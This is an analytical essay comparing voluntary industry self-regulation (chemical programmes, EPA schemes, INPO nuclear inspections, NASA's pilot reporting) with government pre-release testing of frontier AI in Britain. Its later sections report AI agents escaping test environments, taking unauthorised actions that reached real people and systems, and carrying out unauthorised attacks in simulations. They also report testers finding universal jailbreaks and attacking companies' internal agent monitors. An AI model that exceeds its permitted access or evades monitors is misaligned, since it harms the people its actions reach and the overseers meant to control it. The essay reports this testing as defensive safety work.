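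In separate research on accidents, the same two economists found that Responsible Care made plants safer. Firms may have kept the promises that also protected them, since an explosion wrecks the company's own factory, whereas its neighbours suffer most of the harm from its emissions. The association later tightened the programme, and from 2005 every member needed certification by an independent auditor, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*.

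The EPA's 33/50 programme, which began in 1991, asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33 per cent by 1992 and 50 per cent by 1995. Companies could refuse or drop out without penalty, and the 1,300 or so that joined received certificates and good publicity. The agency announced that it had reached the final target a year early, but its total included cuts that firms had made before the programme began and cuts by firms that never joined.

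Economists still disagree about whether joining made a difference. Madhu Khanna and Lisa Damon (1999) found in *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program* that joining reduced chemical firms' releases between 1991 and 1993. They also found that firms were more likely to join if they faced high costs under existing or expected environmental laws. Firms therefore faced some threat from the law when they were asked to join, even though the programme itself contained none.

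Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?*, studied 2,034 individual plants owned by 197 companies that had joined. Only 126 of the plants had made a commitment of their own. Those 126 cut their releases of the 17 chemicals by 46.3 per cent between 1991 and 1995, and the others by 42.8 per cent. After allowing for other differences, Vidovic and Khanna found that a plant's commitment had no effect.

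Bi and Khanna (2012) also studied individual plants, including some whose owners had never joined, and concluded that the programme did work. Vidovic and Khanna's main comparison used only plants owned by companies that had made a promise. Head office may have pushed the plants with no promise of their own to cut emissions too, so the comparison could miss an effect that reached every plant in a company.

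### A rule that never arrived

Metal finishers, which plate and coat metal parts, could join a voluntary programme while facing a specific threat of regulation. In 1995 the EPA proposed strict limits on their waste water. While the proposal was pending, the agency and the industry's trade associations set up the Strategic Goals Program, which ran from the end of 1997 to 2002. Members promised, among other things, to halve the metals they released into air and water, and received free audits and technical advice. The EPA proposed a stricter version of the rule in 2001, but in 2003 it exempted metal finishers because its analysis showed that the rule would close half of the workshops that do this work for other companies.

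Brouhle, Griffiths and Wolverton (2009), in *Evaluating the role of EPA policy levers*, compared 65 plants that joined the programme with 134 that did not. They measured each plant's exposure to the proposed rule by the share of its emissions that came from chemicals the rule would cover. Over the whole period, joining the programme had no statistically significant effect on emissions. Plants that reduced the share of their emissions that came from those chemicals cut their total emissions much more, whether or not they had joined. This held both in the years after the first proposal and in the later years, when the EPA made the proposal stricter.

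The programme may have helped towards the end. Members initially cut their emissions less than other plants, at least on one of the two measures, but after 1999–2000 they cut them more. Brouhle and colleagues suggest that as the rule became more threatening, the industry had to show regulators that its voluntary programme was producing results.

The evidence about the threat is weaker because the threatened chemicals are part of each plant's total emissions, so a plant that cut them for any reason would tend to improve on both measures. The rule also concerned waste water, while the study measured air pollution, on the grounds that the same processes usually cause both. In most of its tests, the study also found that plants with more government inspections in 1995 and 1996 later made larger cuts, and this result does not have the same problem of overlapping measures.

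### Early and late joiners

In the mid-1990s, US electricity companies and the Department of Energy set up Climate Challenge, a programme to reduce greenhouse gases that the companies hoped would make compulsory limits unnecessary. Eric Welch and colleagues found that members did no better than other utilities and may have done worse. Magali Delmas and Maria Montes-Sancho (2010), in *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality*, also found no overall difference, but found that utilities that joined early, unlike those that joined late, cut their emissions more than non-members did.

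The early joiners had been under more political pressure in their home states. They also had more reason to make real cuts, because a programme without results would not have persuaded politicians to hold back from regulating. Once the programme had a good reputation, latecomers could benefit from it with little effort. The metal-finishing study suggests that early members try harder when the threat grows, but it cannot confirm the difference between early and late joiners because it left out plants that joined in 2000 or later.

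Market incentives can also affect whether firms keep their promises, as they did in the European plastics and paper industries (Héritier and Eckert 2008). The incentive was weaker in plastics. Closer monitoring by the European Commission might have made up for this, but two cases are too few to tell.

### Being watched and being threatened

Inspections and threats of punishment usually come together, so it is hard to tell which of them firms respond to. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, tried to separate the two by studying American industrial plants covered by the federal Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Under an EPA policy, firms that find, report and correct their own violations can receive lower penalties, and some of the plants had committed to policing themselves in this way. Short and Toffel examined which of those plants later improved.

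Plants were more likely to keep their promise when regulators closely watched them and their competitors. They were also more likely to keep a promise made without an explicit threat of sanctions. Plants that had often broken the rules were significantly less likely to keep theirs.

A manager who expects close, regular inspections knows that somebody will probably notice an empty promise. Inspecting competitors also helps, because the manager is then less afraid of losing business to a rival that cheats. An inspector can do both without accusing anyone of bad faith.

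An explicit threat gives a plant a different reason to promise. If a regulator tells a factory to report its violations now or face a full investigation, the manager signs to avoid the investigation and has little reason to do more once that danger has passed. Short and Toffel emphasise firms' moral motives for obeying the law. Ayres and Braithwaite also thought an open threat could weaken those motives.

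A simpler explanation is that threats bring in firms that would otherwise never have signed, and those firms are the least willing to do the work. In a hypothetical group of 100 plants, 10 sign without a threat and 8 of them keep their promise. With a threat, 40 sign and 16 keep it. The share of signatories that follow through falls from 80 to 40 per cent, but twice as many plants improve. Short and Toffel's result concerns how likely a plant is to follow through once it has signed, so threats could still do some good overall.

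*Coerced Confessions* (2008), an earlier paper by the same two researchers, found that plants were more likely to report their own violations if they had recently been the target of enforcement. A stronger threat can therefore lead more firms to make promises but a smaller share to keep them, so judging a threat by the number of firms that sign will overestimate how much good it does.

These findings do not show that regulators can do without sanctions. An inspector who finds a violation of the Clean Air Act can start a process that ends in a fine, and plant managers know this. The closely watched plants were therefore also under threat, even if nobody said so. This is close to Ayres and Braithwaite's idea of an agency that can talk softly because its powers are obvious. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation cannot replace traditional enforcement based on deterrence.

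Broader research on corporate crime supports combining enforcement measures. *What Works?* (Natalie Schell-Busey and colleagues, 2016) reviewed studies of how laws, punishments and regulatory agencies' work affect corporate offending. Single measures had mixed results, but combinations had a significant deterrent effect. It also suggested that regular inspections could do a lot of good if regulators combined them with education and cooperation. These findings fit the enforcement pyramid, but the review mostly concerns firms that were breaking binding rules, and it does not show that regulators should apply the measures in the pyramid's order.

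### Why threats are hard to measure

Firms that join a voluntary programme differ from those that do not. Responsible Care attracted firms that were dirtier than others in their line of business, while the metal finishers that joined their programme emitted less on average than those that stayed out. Dirty plants often have more cheap improvements left to make than clean ones, so members and non-members would probably have changed at different rates without any programme.

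Economists try to correct for this by finding something that affects whether a firm joins but has no other effect on its pollution. Vidovic and Khanna used, among other things, whether the EPA had invited a plant's parent company in its first round of letters. The invitation may not meet that condition, because the EPA wrote first to the 600 companies with the largest releases. Vidovic and Khanna also accounted for each plant's earlier emissions, which reduces the problem but may not remove it.

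The effect of a threat is even harder to study, because a proposed law usually threatens a programme's members and non-members alike. If the threat leads every firm to cut pollution by 40 per cent, a comparison between the two groups will show no difference. This may explain some of the disappointing results for voluntary programmes. Those results show that signing up added little, but not how much the whole industry would have polluted without the threat of a law.

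Researchers also have to guess how threatened each firm's managers felt, using indirect measures. Brouhle and colleagues inferred it from a plant's chemicals. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett used each state's conservation group membership, and found that toxic releases fell faster where membership was higher. But members could also embarrass a factory in the local newspaper or take it to court, so fear of a new law may not explain the faster decline. Regulators also tend to threaten the industries that give them the most trouble, which can make threats look less effective than they are.

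### What carries over to AI developers

Experience with Responsible Care and Climate Challenge suggests that a signed testing agreement is weak evidence of cooperation. How long testers had with a model, which version they received and what the company changed afterwards are better evidence. King and Lenox suspect that self-regulation may need sanctions from "informed outsiders", and contrast chemicals with nuclear power, where a government regulator backed the industry's own inspectors. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King adds that effective programmes rely on both clear, impartial checks and pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation.

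The size of these effects cannot be used to predict results in AI testing. The pollution studies report averages across hundreds or thousands of plants, and an average cut in emissions is useful even if some plants do nothing. With five leading AI developers, one refusal may leave the most dangerous model untested. Governments also lack an AI equivalent of the toxic emissions reports, which can be compared across years because a pound of a given chemical stays the same. Each new AI model may have abilities that last year's tests did not cover.

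A small industry has some advantages, because each developer can watch the others and is large enough to suffer if an accident damages the whole industry's reputation. Similar incentives help to explain why big, well-known chemical firms joined Responsible Care, but they did not make the firms improve faster after joining.

Metal finishers also had a private reason to act early. A plant that stopped using a chemical before it was regulated would pay less to comply if the rule came, whatever its competitors did. An AI company gains less by opening a model to testers this year, because next year's compulsory tests would cover a different model and cost nearly as much as if it had never volunteered. It might gain experience and a say in how the tests work, but it would still have much of the incentive to free-ride shown in the earlier example of five companies.

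Short and Toffel's results favour close watching and unspoken threats, but EPA inspectors had a legal right to enter the plants. This is the biggest difference from a voluntary AI regime, in which testers can watch a company only if it lets them in. The government may therefore need a threat to get the access that would make threats less necessary. A law that required companies only to give testers access would remove this difficulty, provided that testers could recognise when access was only nominal and that somebody in government was willing to act on their complaints.

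## Nuclear plants and airlines: two ways to get safety information from firms

Two American organisations have collected sensitive safety information for decades without a legal right to demand it. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) inspects nuclear power stations on behalf of the companies that run them. NASA runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which takes confidential reports of mistakes and hazards from pilots and other aviation workers. Neither can close a plant or ground an aircraft. INPO works alongside a federal regulator that can shut down its members' plants, while ASRS attracts reports partly by protecting the people who file them from the aviation regulator.

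### How INPO inspects its members

US electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. A presidential commission had told them that obeying the regulations was not enough and that they should police their own standards. Congress's auditors, the GAO, reported in *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991) that INPO inspected each plant about every 17 months. Its criteria were stricter than the minimum set by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator. INPO had no legal authority over the companies and relied on peer pressure.

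At the end of an inspection, INPO's staff present their findings to the company's senior executives and give the plant an overall rating. In the 1980s the worst rating was a 5. INPO keeps its findings from the public. However, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010), chief executives must attend a meeting where they discuss each other's plant evaluations. Michael Morris, the chairman of American Electric Power, said he always knew what was going on at his company's two nuclear reactors but knew less about two of its coal-fired units.

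The other executives have reason to care. According to the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, the industry recognises that any one company's actions affect all the others. The political scientist Joseph Rees titled his 1994 book on INPO *Hostages of Each Other*.

Insurance also ties the companies together. INPO sends its evaluations to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a utility-sponsored insurer that covers damage to plants and part of the cost of replacement electricity when a reactor is out of action. In an opinion piece, Devanney argues that federal law also made the companies insurers of each other's accidents, and that a plant outside INPO would find it almost impossible to get cover. If he is right, companies have little choice but to join INPO, although membership is formally voluntary.

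### What happened at Peach Bottom

INPO spent more than two years trying to improve the Peach Bottom nuclear station in Pennsylvania by private pressure. Zack Pate, INPO's president, recounted the history in a letter to a board member of the plant's operator, the Philadelphia Electric Company. The company's president, Austin, forwarded the letter to the NRC (Austin 1988).

In December 1984 INPO's inspectors told the company's two top executives in person that they had found performance declining and supervisors unwilling to correct their staff. INPO returned a year later, sooner than normal, and gave the plant a rating of 5. Pate wrote to the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low". The company's managers were defensive when they met the inspectors, so INPO sent the chief executive another letter.

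In April 1986 Pate met the two executives privately after operators had mishandled the control rods, which regulate the nuclear reaction. An INPO team returned to check on progress and found more problems with the operators. In June the NRC fined the company $200,000 for operators' errors, which NRC officials blamed partly on complacency among the staff. INPO inspected again in October, saw some improvement and raised the rating to 4.

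On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on shift. It no longer had "reasonable assurance" that the company would run the plant safely, according to its *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988). Six General Electric engineers, whom the company had hired to make its operators more professional, told the NRC about the sleeping after complaining to the company's managers without success. INPO had correctly identified weak supervision, but it seems not to have known about the sleeping, and its latest rating of the plant had gone up.

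After the shutdown, the chief executive asked INPO for help, and INPO formed a panel of five industry advisers. In August, Pate told a committee of the board that the company's recovery plan might satisfy the NRC, but the underlying problems lay at head office, where nothing fundamental had changed. INPO inspected the plant again in September and put it back in the lowest category. When its staff presented their findings in October, the chief executive asked why they were telling him about all these problems when the company had just reorganised.

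In December INPO asked to see the company's own investigation of the sleeping. The company refused, then agreed when Pate insisted. The file contained interviews in which witnesses described video games, rubber-band fights and one occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep.

Pate's letter of 11 January 1988 called the situation "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". He told the board that moving the same managers to new positions would not be enough, and that nobody at head office appeared to have answered for what had happened. He also asked the company to show the letter to its insurer, the plant's co-owners and the heads of the NRC. INPO had bypassed the executives by writing to the board, and was now pressing the company to share INPO's confidential findings with people who could seriously harm it.

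Austin told the NRC that the letter raised no new substantive issues. He resigned on 3 February, after INPO's criticisms had become public, according to a chronology by the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert. The NRC's *Philadelphia Electric Company (PECO) Nuclear Management Update* records that in March the company announced a new president and a new head of nuclear operations, and said that its chief executive would retire.

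INPO deserves only part of the credit. The plant had been idle for nine months when Pate wrote, and the company was already looking for an outsider to lead its nuclear business. NRC officials had also rejected the company's attempt to treat the trouble as confined to the plant. The NRC's chairman told Congress that the company needed substantial changes in personnel at all levels. Under NRC (1988) policy, a plant closed for safety reasons could not restart until its owner had made the necessary corrections, so the company had to keep paying for an idle plant until then.

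The episode is evidence against the view in Claims Journal that INPO does not owe its effectiveness to federal authority and public embarrassment. At Peach Bottom, private pressure failed for more than two years, and the company replaced its leaders only after a federal shutdown and a public scandal. INPO may have succeeded without either at plants where executives listened. Such successes attract less attention, and one failure is little evidence of how common they were.

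The NRC could have closed the plant at any time during those two years, and the company still changed too little. Its executives may not have believed that the regulator would do it. INPO supplied the lower levels of the enforcement pyramid and the NRC supplied the apex, but the company took the NRC's power to close the plant seriously only after the NRC had used it.

### The case against secrecy

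INPO's officials told GAO that publishing its evaluations would make companies defensive and less candid. They said managers worried about their public reputation would aim to meet the legal requirements rather than exceed them, and to avoid criticism. A federal court accepted a similar argument in 1990, when it let the NRC keep some of INPO's reports on safety incidents confidential.

Secrecy can keep the public from learning about safety problems. When the NRC found a problem that might affect several plants, it usually issued a public notice, about 90 a year. On about 12 occasions in two years it decided not to, because INPO had already warned the industry privately. One case concerned faulty settings on a type of relief valve at three plants. People living near other plants with the same valve might not have known about the problem, although the companies did. GAO recommended that the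 NRC issue its notices whether or not INPO had sent a warning.

A regulator may also do less of its own work if it trusts a private inspector. The NRC did ten special inspections of plant management in 1981, then cut them to three to six a year because INPO was doing similar inspections. NRC staff thought INPO's were more thorough, so the decision may have been sensible, but it left outsiders with fewer ways to check. By 1991, GAO had found no evidence that the NRC was relying on INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections. From August 1990, the NRC required its inspectors at each plant to read INPO's evaluations, though they could not take copies away or base regulatory action on them.

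The Peach Bottom case weakens INPO's argument that secrecy produces candour. The company's managers were defensive in private meetings, and they initially withheld their own investigation from INPO even though it had promised confidentiality.

### Why pilots report their own mistakes

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Dulles airport, outside Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks before, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

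The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can fine pilots and suspend their licences, started a reporting programme in spring 1975 and promised not to discipline people for most of the violations they reported. Six months later it had received no reports, according to Linda Connell, a former director of the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), interviewed in AOPA's *Safety through confidentiality*. Pilots had reason to be wary. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) describes an earlier FAA programme for reporting near-collisions. After the agency withdrew its promise of immunity, reports fell so sharply that it abandoned the programme.

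The airline pilots' union argued that someone other than the FAA should receive the reports. NASA took over in April 1976 and received 1,464 in the first three months, according to *NASA aviation safety reporting system*, an early account of the programme. Both this account and Eisenbraun's describe a sharp rise, but Eisenbraun puts it at about tenfold, which implies that the FAA had received a few reports after all.

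The FAA offered leniency both before and after the change. The main difference was that reports now went to an agency with no power to punish anyone. This is good evidence for separating the people who collect information from the people who enforce the rules. The evidence is imperfect because the FAA also persuaded the main aviation organisations to recommend the new system to their members.

NASA's procedure is designed so that the agency has no names to hand over. Each report form has a strip with the reporter's details. An analyst may phone the reporter with questions. NASA then stamps the strip, returns it as a receipt and removes anything in the report that could identify the people involved. It keeps no copy of the strip unless the report describes an accident or a crime, which it must pass on to the authorities.

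William Reynard, another former director of ASRS, distinguishes two kinds of protection. Under "use immunity", the FAA cannot use a report to NASA as evidence against anyone. "Transactional immunity" spares the reporter a penalty even if the FAA learns of the offence another way, such as from an air traffic controller. In *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, Reynard concludes that a reporting system might succeed without transactional immunity but could not without use immunity.

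The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out who can currently avoid a penalty. The violation must have been inadvertent, the person must prove that they sent NASA a report within 10 days, and the FAA must not have found them in violation of its rules during the previous five years. Accidents, crimes and conduct that shows a lack of competence do not qualify. Even when the FAA waives the penalty, it can still formally find that the person broke the rules. The law firm Shackelford describes a case in which a pilot got no protection because the appeal body decided that the pilot's conduct had been neither deliberate nor inadvertent.

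The original terms were more generous, since one report protected everybody involved in an incident. In 1979 the head of the FAA, Langhorne Bond, tried to abolish the waiver. He said it had blocked 116 cases against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, when the agency had completed 324. He also complained that at least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file a report whenever they might have broken a rule. The chairman of a congressional subcommittee replied that more than a quarter of the blocked cases had failed because the FAA had not checked with NASA in time.

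They compromised by protecting only the person who filed the report. Critics feared that people would file fewer reports, but the number kept growing, from about 3,000 a year in the early days to 32,000 by the time of *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997). This supports Reynard's view that the promise not to use reports as evidence matters more than the waiver. Some of the growth may be due to more air traffic and better publicity.

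In 2017 the system received 94,302 reports. It now generally receives more than 10,000 a month, and the total since 1976 exceeds 2.3 million, according to NASA. Some reports have led directly to changes. Two pilots reported that controllers near Las Vegas had assigned them an altitude of 3,500 feet, which one of them later learned was 1,300 feet below the safe minimum. NASA alerted the FAA, which changed the procedure.

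### Is this information without a threat?

ASRS is the strongest counterexample to the claim that people share safety information only under threat. Pilots report thousands of their own errors to an agency that cannot punish them, whereas INPO had to push one company for years before it told the truth. Hodges (2016), in *Ethical Business Regulation*, concludes more generally that people do not volunteer information if they fear blame, and he doubts that harsher penalties improve compliance.

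But the waiver is valuable only because the FAA can punish pilots who do not report, so the system's success depends partly on that power. A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude knows that a controller may have seen it. Reporting it to NASA cannot make matters worse and may save the pilot's licence.

That explanation is incomplete. Connell told AOPA that about 42 per cent of reports do not involve broken rules, so the people who file them gain no protection from a penalty. Many seem to report because they want flying to be safer, including for themselves, since they work on aircraft. Reynard adds that people would stop reporting if they saw no results, so NASA sends each of them a thank-you letter and its latest safety newsletter.

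### What the reports leave out

Nobody knows how many incidents go unreported. Airline and air-taxi pilots sent more than half of the 8,846 reports that NASA received in February 2026, while mechanics sent 260. Mechanics may see fewer hazards, or they may be less used to reporting them.

The same uncertainty affects the newer Aviation Safety Action Programs, in which employees report to their own airline and the FAA offers limited immunity. The Air Charter Safety Foundation (ACSF) runs one for smaller operators and received 2,079 reports in 2025. When reports of rule violations fell that year, the foundation suggested that safety might have improved or that fewer employees were taking part. The aviation news service AIN (2025) thought lower participation might be the more likely explanation, because NASA was still receiving about 11,000 reports a month. Yet ACSF's *2025 ASAP Annual Safety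 Overview* treated the decline as an encouraging sign and said the foundation would watch for "reporting fatigue". A later ACSF review (2026) acknowledged that the figures could show where risks were concentrated but not how much the risk had changed.

Voluntary reports are therefore a good way to find hazards that nobody had noticed but a poor way to prove that a particular operator is safe, and AI testers need to do both.

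### Which conditions AI developers meet

Frontier AI has fewer leading firms than nuclear power, where the NRC counted 27 members of INPO. The chief executives of the AI companies could easily meet to discuss each other's test results, and an accident at one company could damage them all. But nuclear companies in the 1980s mostly sold electricity in separate territories, and they lent staff to INPO to inspect one another's plants. AI companies compete for the same customers and would not want a rival's engineers to examine an unreleased model. Using government testers avoids that problem, but it also removes the pressure of being judged by peers. AI developers also have no mutual insurer that would make each of them pay for the others' accidents.

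Confidential reporting is harder with so few AI firms. NASA can hide one pilot among thousands, but if testers warned the industry about a dangerous ability in a new frontier model, most readers could guess which company had built it. Anonymous warnings would work better for a weakness that several models share, such as a trick that gets past their safeguards. The company that built a model also usually has to fix its flaws itself, while the FAA could correct the Las Vegas procedure without knowing who had reported it.

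Like NASA, CAISI and UK AISI have no power to punish. But NASA is independent of the department that regulates aviation, while CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which used export controls against AI models in June 2026. A developer therefore cannot be sure that the testers will not share what it shows them. A rule like the FAA's would bar other officials from using test results against a company that had cooperated fully. This would reduce the expected loss from a damaging finding, which was the main reason for refusal in the earlier calculations.

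Such a rule would need exclusions too. A company that did not know its model could help someone make a weapon is similar to a pilot who misheard an instruction. Once testers have told the company, releasing the model unchanged is a deliberate choice, and ASRS has never protected deliberate choices. The protection could reasonably cover what testers find, but not a company's decision to ignore it.

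Staying silent would also have to carry some risk for developers. Controllers, radar and other crews can expose a pilot who says nothing, but before a model's release hardly anyone outside the company can see what it does. The people best placed to expose a silent developer work inside it, as employees or as contractors like the six engineers at Peach Bottom. ASRS accepts reports from individuals without needing their employers' permission. An AI equivalent could do the same, although a manager of a small research team might work out who wrote a report even without a name on it.

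## Britain: voluntary testing and a promised law

In 2024 Britain's incoming government promised a law to bind the few companies that build the most powerful AI models. More than two years later it has not passed one, yet in that time UK AISI gained more and deeper access to those companies' models. This fits poorly with the theory that firms cooperate because they fear regulation. The access first broke down in September 2026, when the US government asked American companies to withhold new models from British testers.

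### From Bletchley to a missing bill

In November 2023 the British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. There, a group of governments and leading AI companies agreed that governments should help test new models before and after release. They set no minimum period for testing and no penalty for refusing it. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, launched UK AISI the same month, and his government stated from the start that the institute was not a regulator.

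At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish the level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. On outside testing, they promised only to consider the results of external evaluations "as appropriate", for example from independent evaluators or their home governments. Most of the signatories had their headquarters outside Britain, so this promise gave British testers no particular claim on them.

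Labour's manifesto for the July 2024 election promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Labour won, but in the King's Speech, which lists a new government's planned laws, ministers said only that they would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" and named no AI bill. According to a briefing by the campaign group ControlAI, Peter Kyle, the new technology secretary, said that Labour would work to make the companies' commitments mandatory. In November 2024 he promised legislation within a year.

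Ministers then repeatedly postponed the bill. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that they had delayed it until the summer at the earliest, partly to stay in step with the new Trump administration. In June the newspaper reported a further delay of at least a year, because ministers now wanted a broader bill that also covered copyright. By July 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was defending voluntary testing and would say only that legislation might eventually play a part, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

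That summer several AI agents broke out of test environments and reached real computer systems. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) told Parliament about £115 million for AI biosecurity and incident response and about a bill on the cyber defences of critical services, but mentioned no bill on frontier models. A month later, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that the government could not agree on how far the rules should go or which risks they should address. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that ministers were planning "tweaks to legislation". On 18 November the MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee confirmed in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI.

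A company had some reason to take the threat of legislation seriously in July 2024, when a government with a large majority had just promised a bill, but much less reason a year later. Disagreement within the government over the bill's purpose probably weakened the threat further, as the European Commission's internal split had weakened the threat to the plastics and paper industries.

### What the testers obtained

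UK AISI announced in its third progress report, in February 2024, that it had begun testing models before release. The first results it published, announced that May in its *Fourth progress report*, came from models that were already public. By October 2024 it had reported on four language models and carried out "several" pre-release tests. Late that year it published two joint evaluations with its American counterpart, one of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and one of OpenAI's o1. The testers had received both models before the public did.

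In 2025 government testers examined the companies' safeguards in more depth. That September, Anthropic and OpenAI both said they had given the testers unreleased versions of their safeguards and information about how these worked. Anthropic reported that the testers had found a new kind of universal jailbreak, a method of getting past a model's safeguards that works on many different harmful requests. Anthropic redesigned the safeguards rather than patching the one weakness. OpenAI said that UK AISI had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its protections against biological misuse, and that some of the reports had led to fixes.

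In December 2025 UK AISI published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, based on two years of tests on more than 30 models. AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it examined, but they were becoming harder to find. For two models released six months apart, the time needed to find one that worked for biological misuse rose from about 10 minutes to more than 7 hours. AISI's testing probably contributed to this improvement, though companies' own staff and other outsiders were also attacking the models. The total includes models that were already on the market, so it overstates how often companies gave early access.

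The AI Security Institute's access deepened again in 2026. According to its published updates, it agreed in May to work with Microsoft on dangerous abilities and safeguards, and by July it was attacking the internal monitors that frontier companies use on their own AI agents. Narayan told Parliament on 8 July that the institute had received recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute's pre-release tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities.

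In late July UK AISI ran 122 cyber tests with internet access on and the companies' cyber filters switched off, to see the most the models could do. eWeek reported that in 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions (17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol), some of which reached real people and systems. Few companies offering only token access would let outsiders test their models this way. The published account also embarrassed both companies and the institute.

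The public record still has large gaps. Meta and xAI, which signed the Seoul commitments, were not among the three companies that Narayan named. UK AISI has not published a list showing how long it had each model, which version it received and which of its requests the company refused. Without such a list, outsiders can identify cases where UK AISI clearly had real access, but they cannot tell how often access came late or was too restricted to be useful.

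### When Washington asked to go first

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to a group of American organisations without submitting it to UK AISI. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reports that the company had never bypassed the institute before. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, cites a Financial Times report that it had given similar American bodies access. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Fable 5.1, which was available to the public, as the same model with stricter safeguards. British testers therefore missed the chance to examine the model behind a mass-market product before its release.

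On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with UK AISI until American agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and an official said it was meant to ensure US systems were secure first (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The request covered Claude Opus 5.5 and two versions of GPT-6, which the companies had launched two days earlier (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

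The British government has not been reported to have imposed any penalty. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic's refusal worried officials in Whitehall and at the institute. Publicly, the Cabinet Office said that UK AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic". Britain stayed at the bottom of the enforcement pyramid because it had no stronger measure ready.

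The US government withdrew its request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, but that is the time between the two newspaper reports. Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 more than three weeks before the first report.

The White House's request was not binding. But in June the US Commerce Department had used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market, which gave any American developer a new reason to think that refusing could harm its business. The shadow of hierarchy was therefore affecting British testing, though the pressure came from the US government. Anthropic may have had other motives. For instance, UK AISI's account of the July incident had appeared only weeks before the release of Mythos 5.1, though nobody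 has produced evidence that this influenced the decision.

### Did companies fear a law or want the help?

UK AISI offers companies benefits that are hard to get elsewhere. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, part of Britain's signals intelligence agency, and can draw on secret information about what hostile states and terrorists are trying to do. Its specialists test models for free. A company that takes part can tell customers that a government has examined its product, and it stays on good terms with the British government, a possible buyer. Britain signed agreements with Anthropic in February 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025 that covered both the use of AI in public services and cooperation on security.

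The timing supports this explanation. Access grew after ministers began to postpone the bill in early 2025, whereas it should have shrunk, or at least stopped growing, if companies had shared their models mainly to prevent a law. But other things changed in the same months. UK AISI became able to run more tests, and newer models were more dangerous, which made expert advice more valuable. The European Union also began to apply its own rules to general-purpose models in August 2025, so the overall threat of regulation faded less than the threat of a British law.

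Three companies gave access and others apparently gave less, although a British law would have applied to every leading developer. This difference is weaker evidence against fear of the law as a motive than it first appears, because an industry-wide threat can also produce uneven cooperation, as in Dawson and Segerson's example of one firm doing all the work.

How companies responded to the results is better evidence of their motives. A company that wanted only to placate legislators could let testers in, announce the partnership and change very little, as many chemical firms did under Responsible Care. Anthropic went to the expense of redesigning its safeguards. OpenAI also made fixes, and both companies gave the testers information that helped them attack the products. The companies seem to have wanted to find the flaws. The main weakness of this evidence is that they chose which examples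 to publicise.

Reputation alone seems too weak a motive, because UK AISI also publishes findings that reflect badly on companies. On 28 September 2026, during the dispute with Washington, it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models.

Better evidence would come from a change in Britain's threat to legislate while American policy stayed the same. If ministers introduced a bill and companies that had held back, such as Meta, then allowed testing of their models, the change could be credited to the threat. If ministers formally abandoned the bill and access continued, self-interest would look like the stronger cause. Company documents showing why executives agreed to testing, and the dates and terms of access for every model, would also help, but none of this is public.

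On the evidence so far, self-interest explains the British record better than fear of a British law. It also helps explain why the arrangement was so easy to interrupt. Suppose that testing costs a company $20m in delay and staff time but brings it $25m worth of advice and goodwill. The company gains $5m, so it shares its model for testing without being threatened. Then the US government asks it not to, and the company thinks that sharing the model anyway would add a 5 per cent chance of a $200m penalty. This raises the expected cost of sharing by $10m, so the company stops. Britain could have reversed the decision by threatening a penalty with an expected cost of a little more than $5m, but it had no threat to make.

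### Whether the testers should have legal powers

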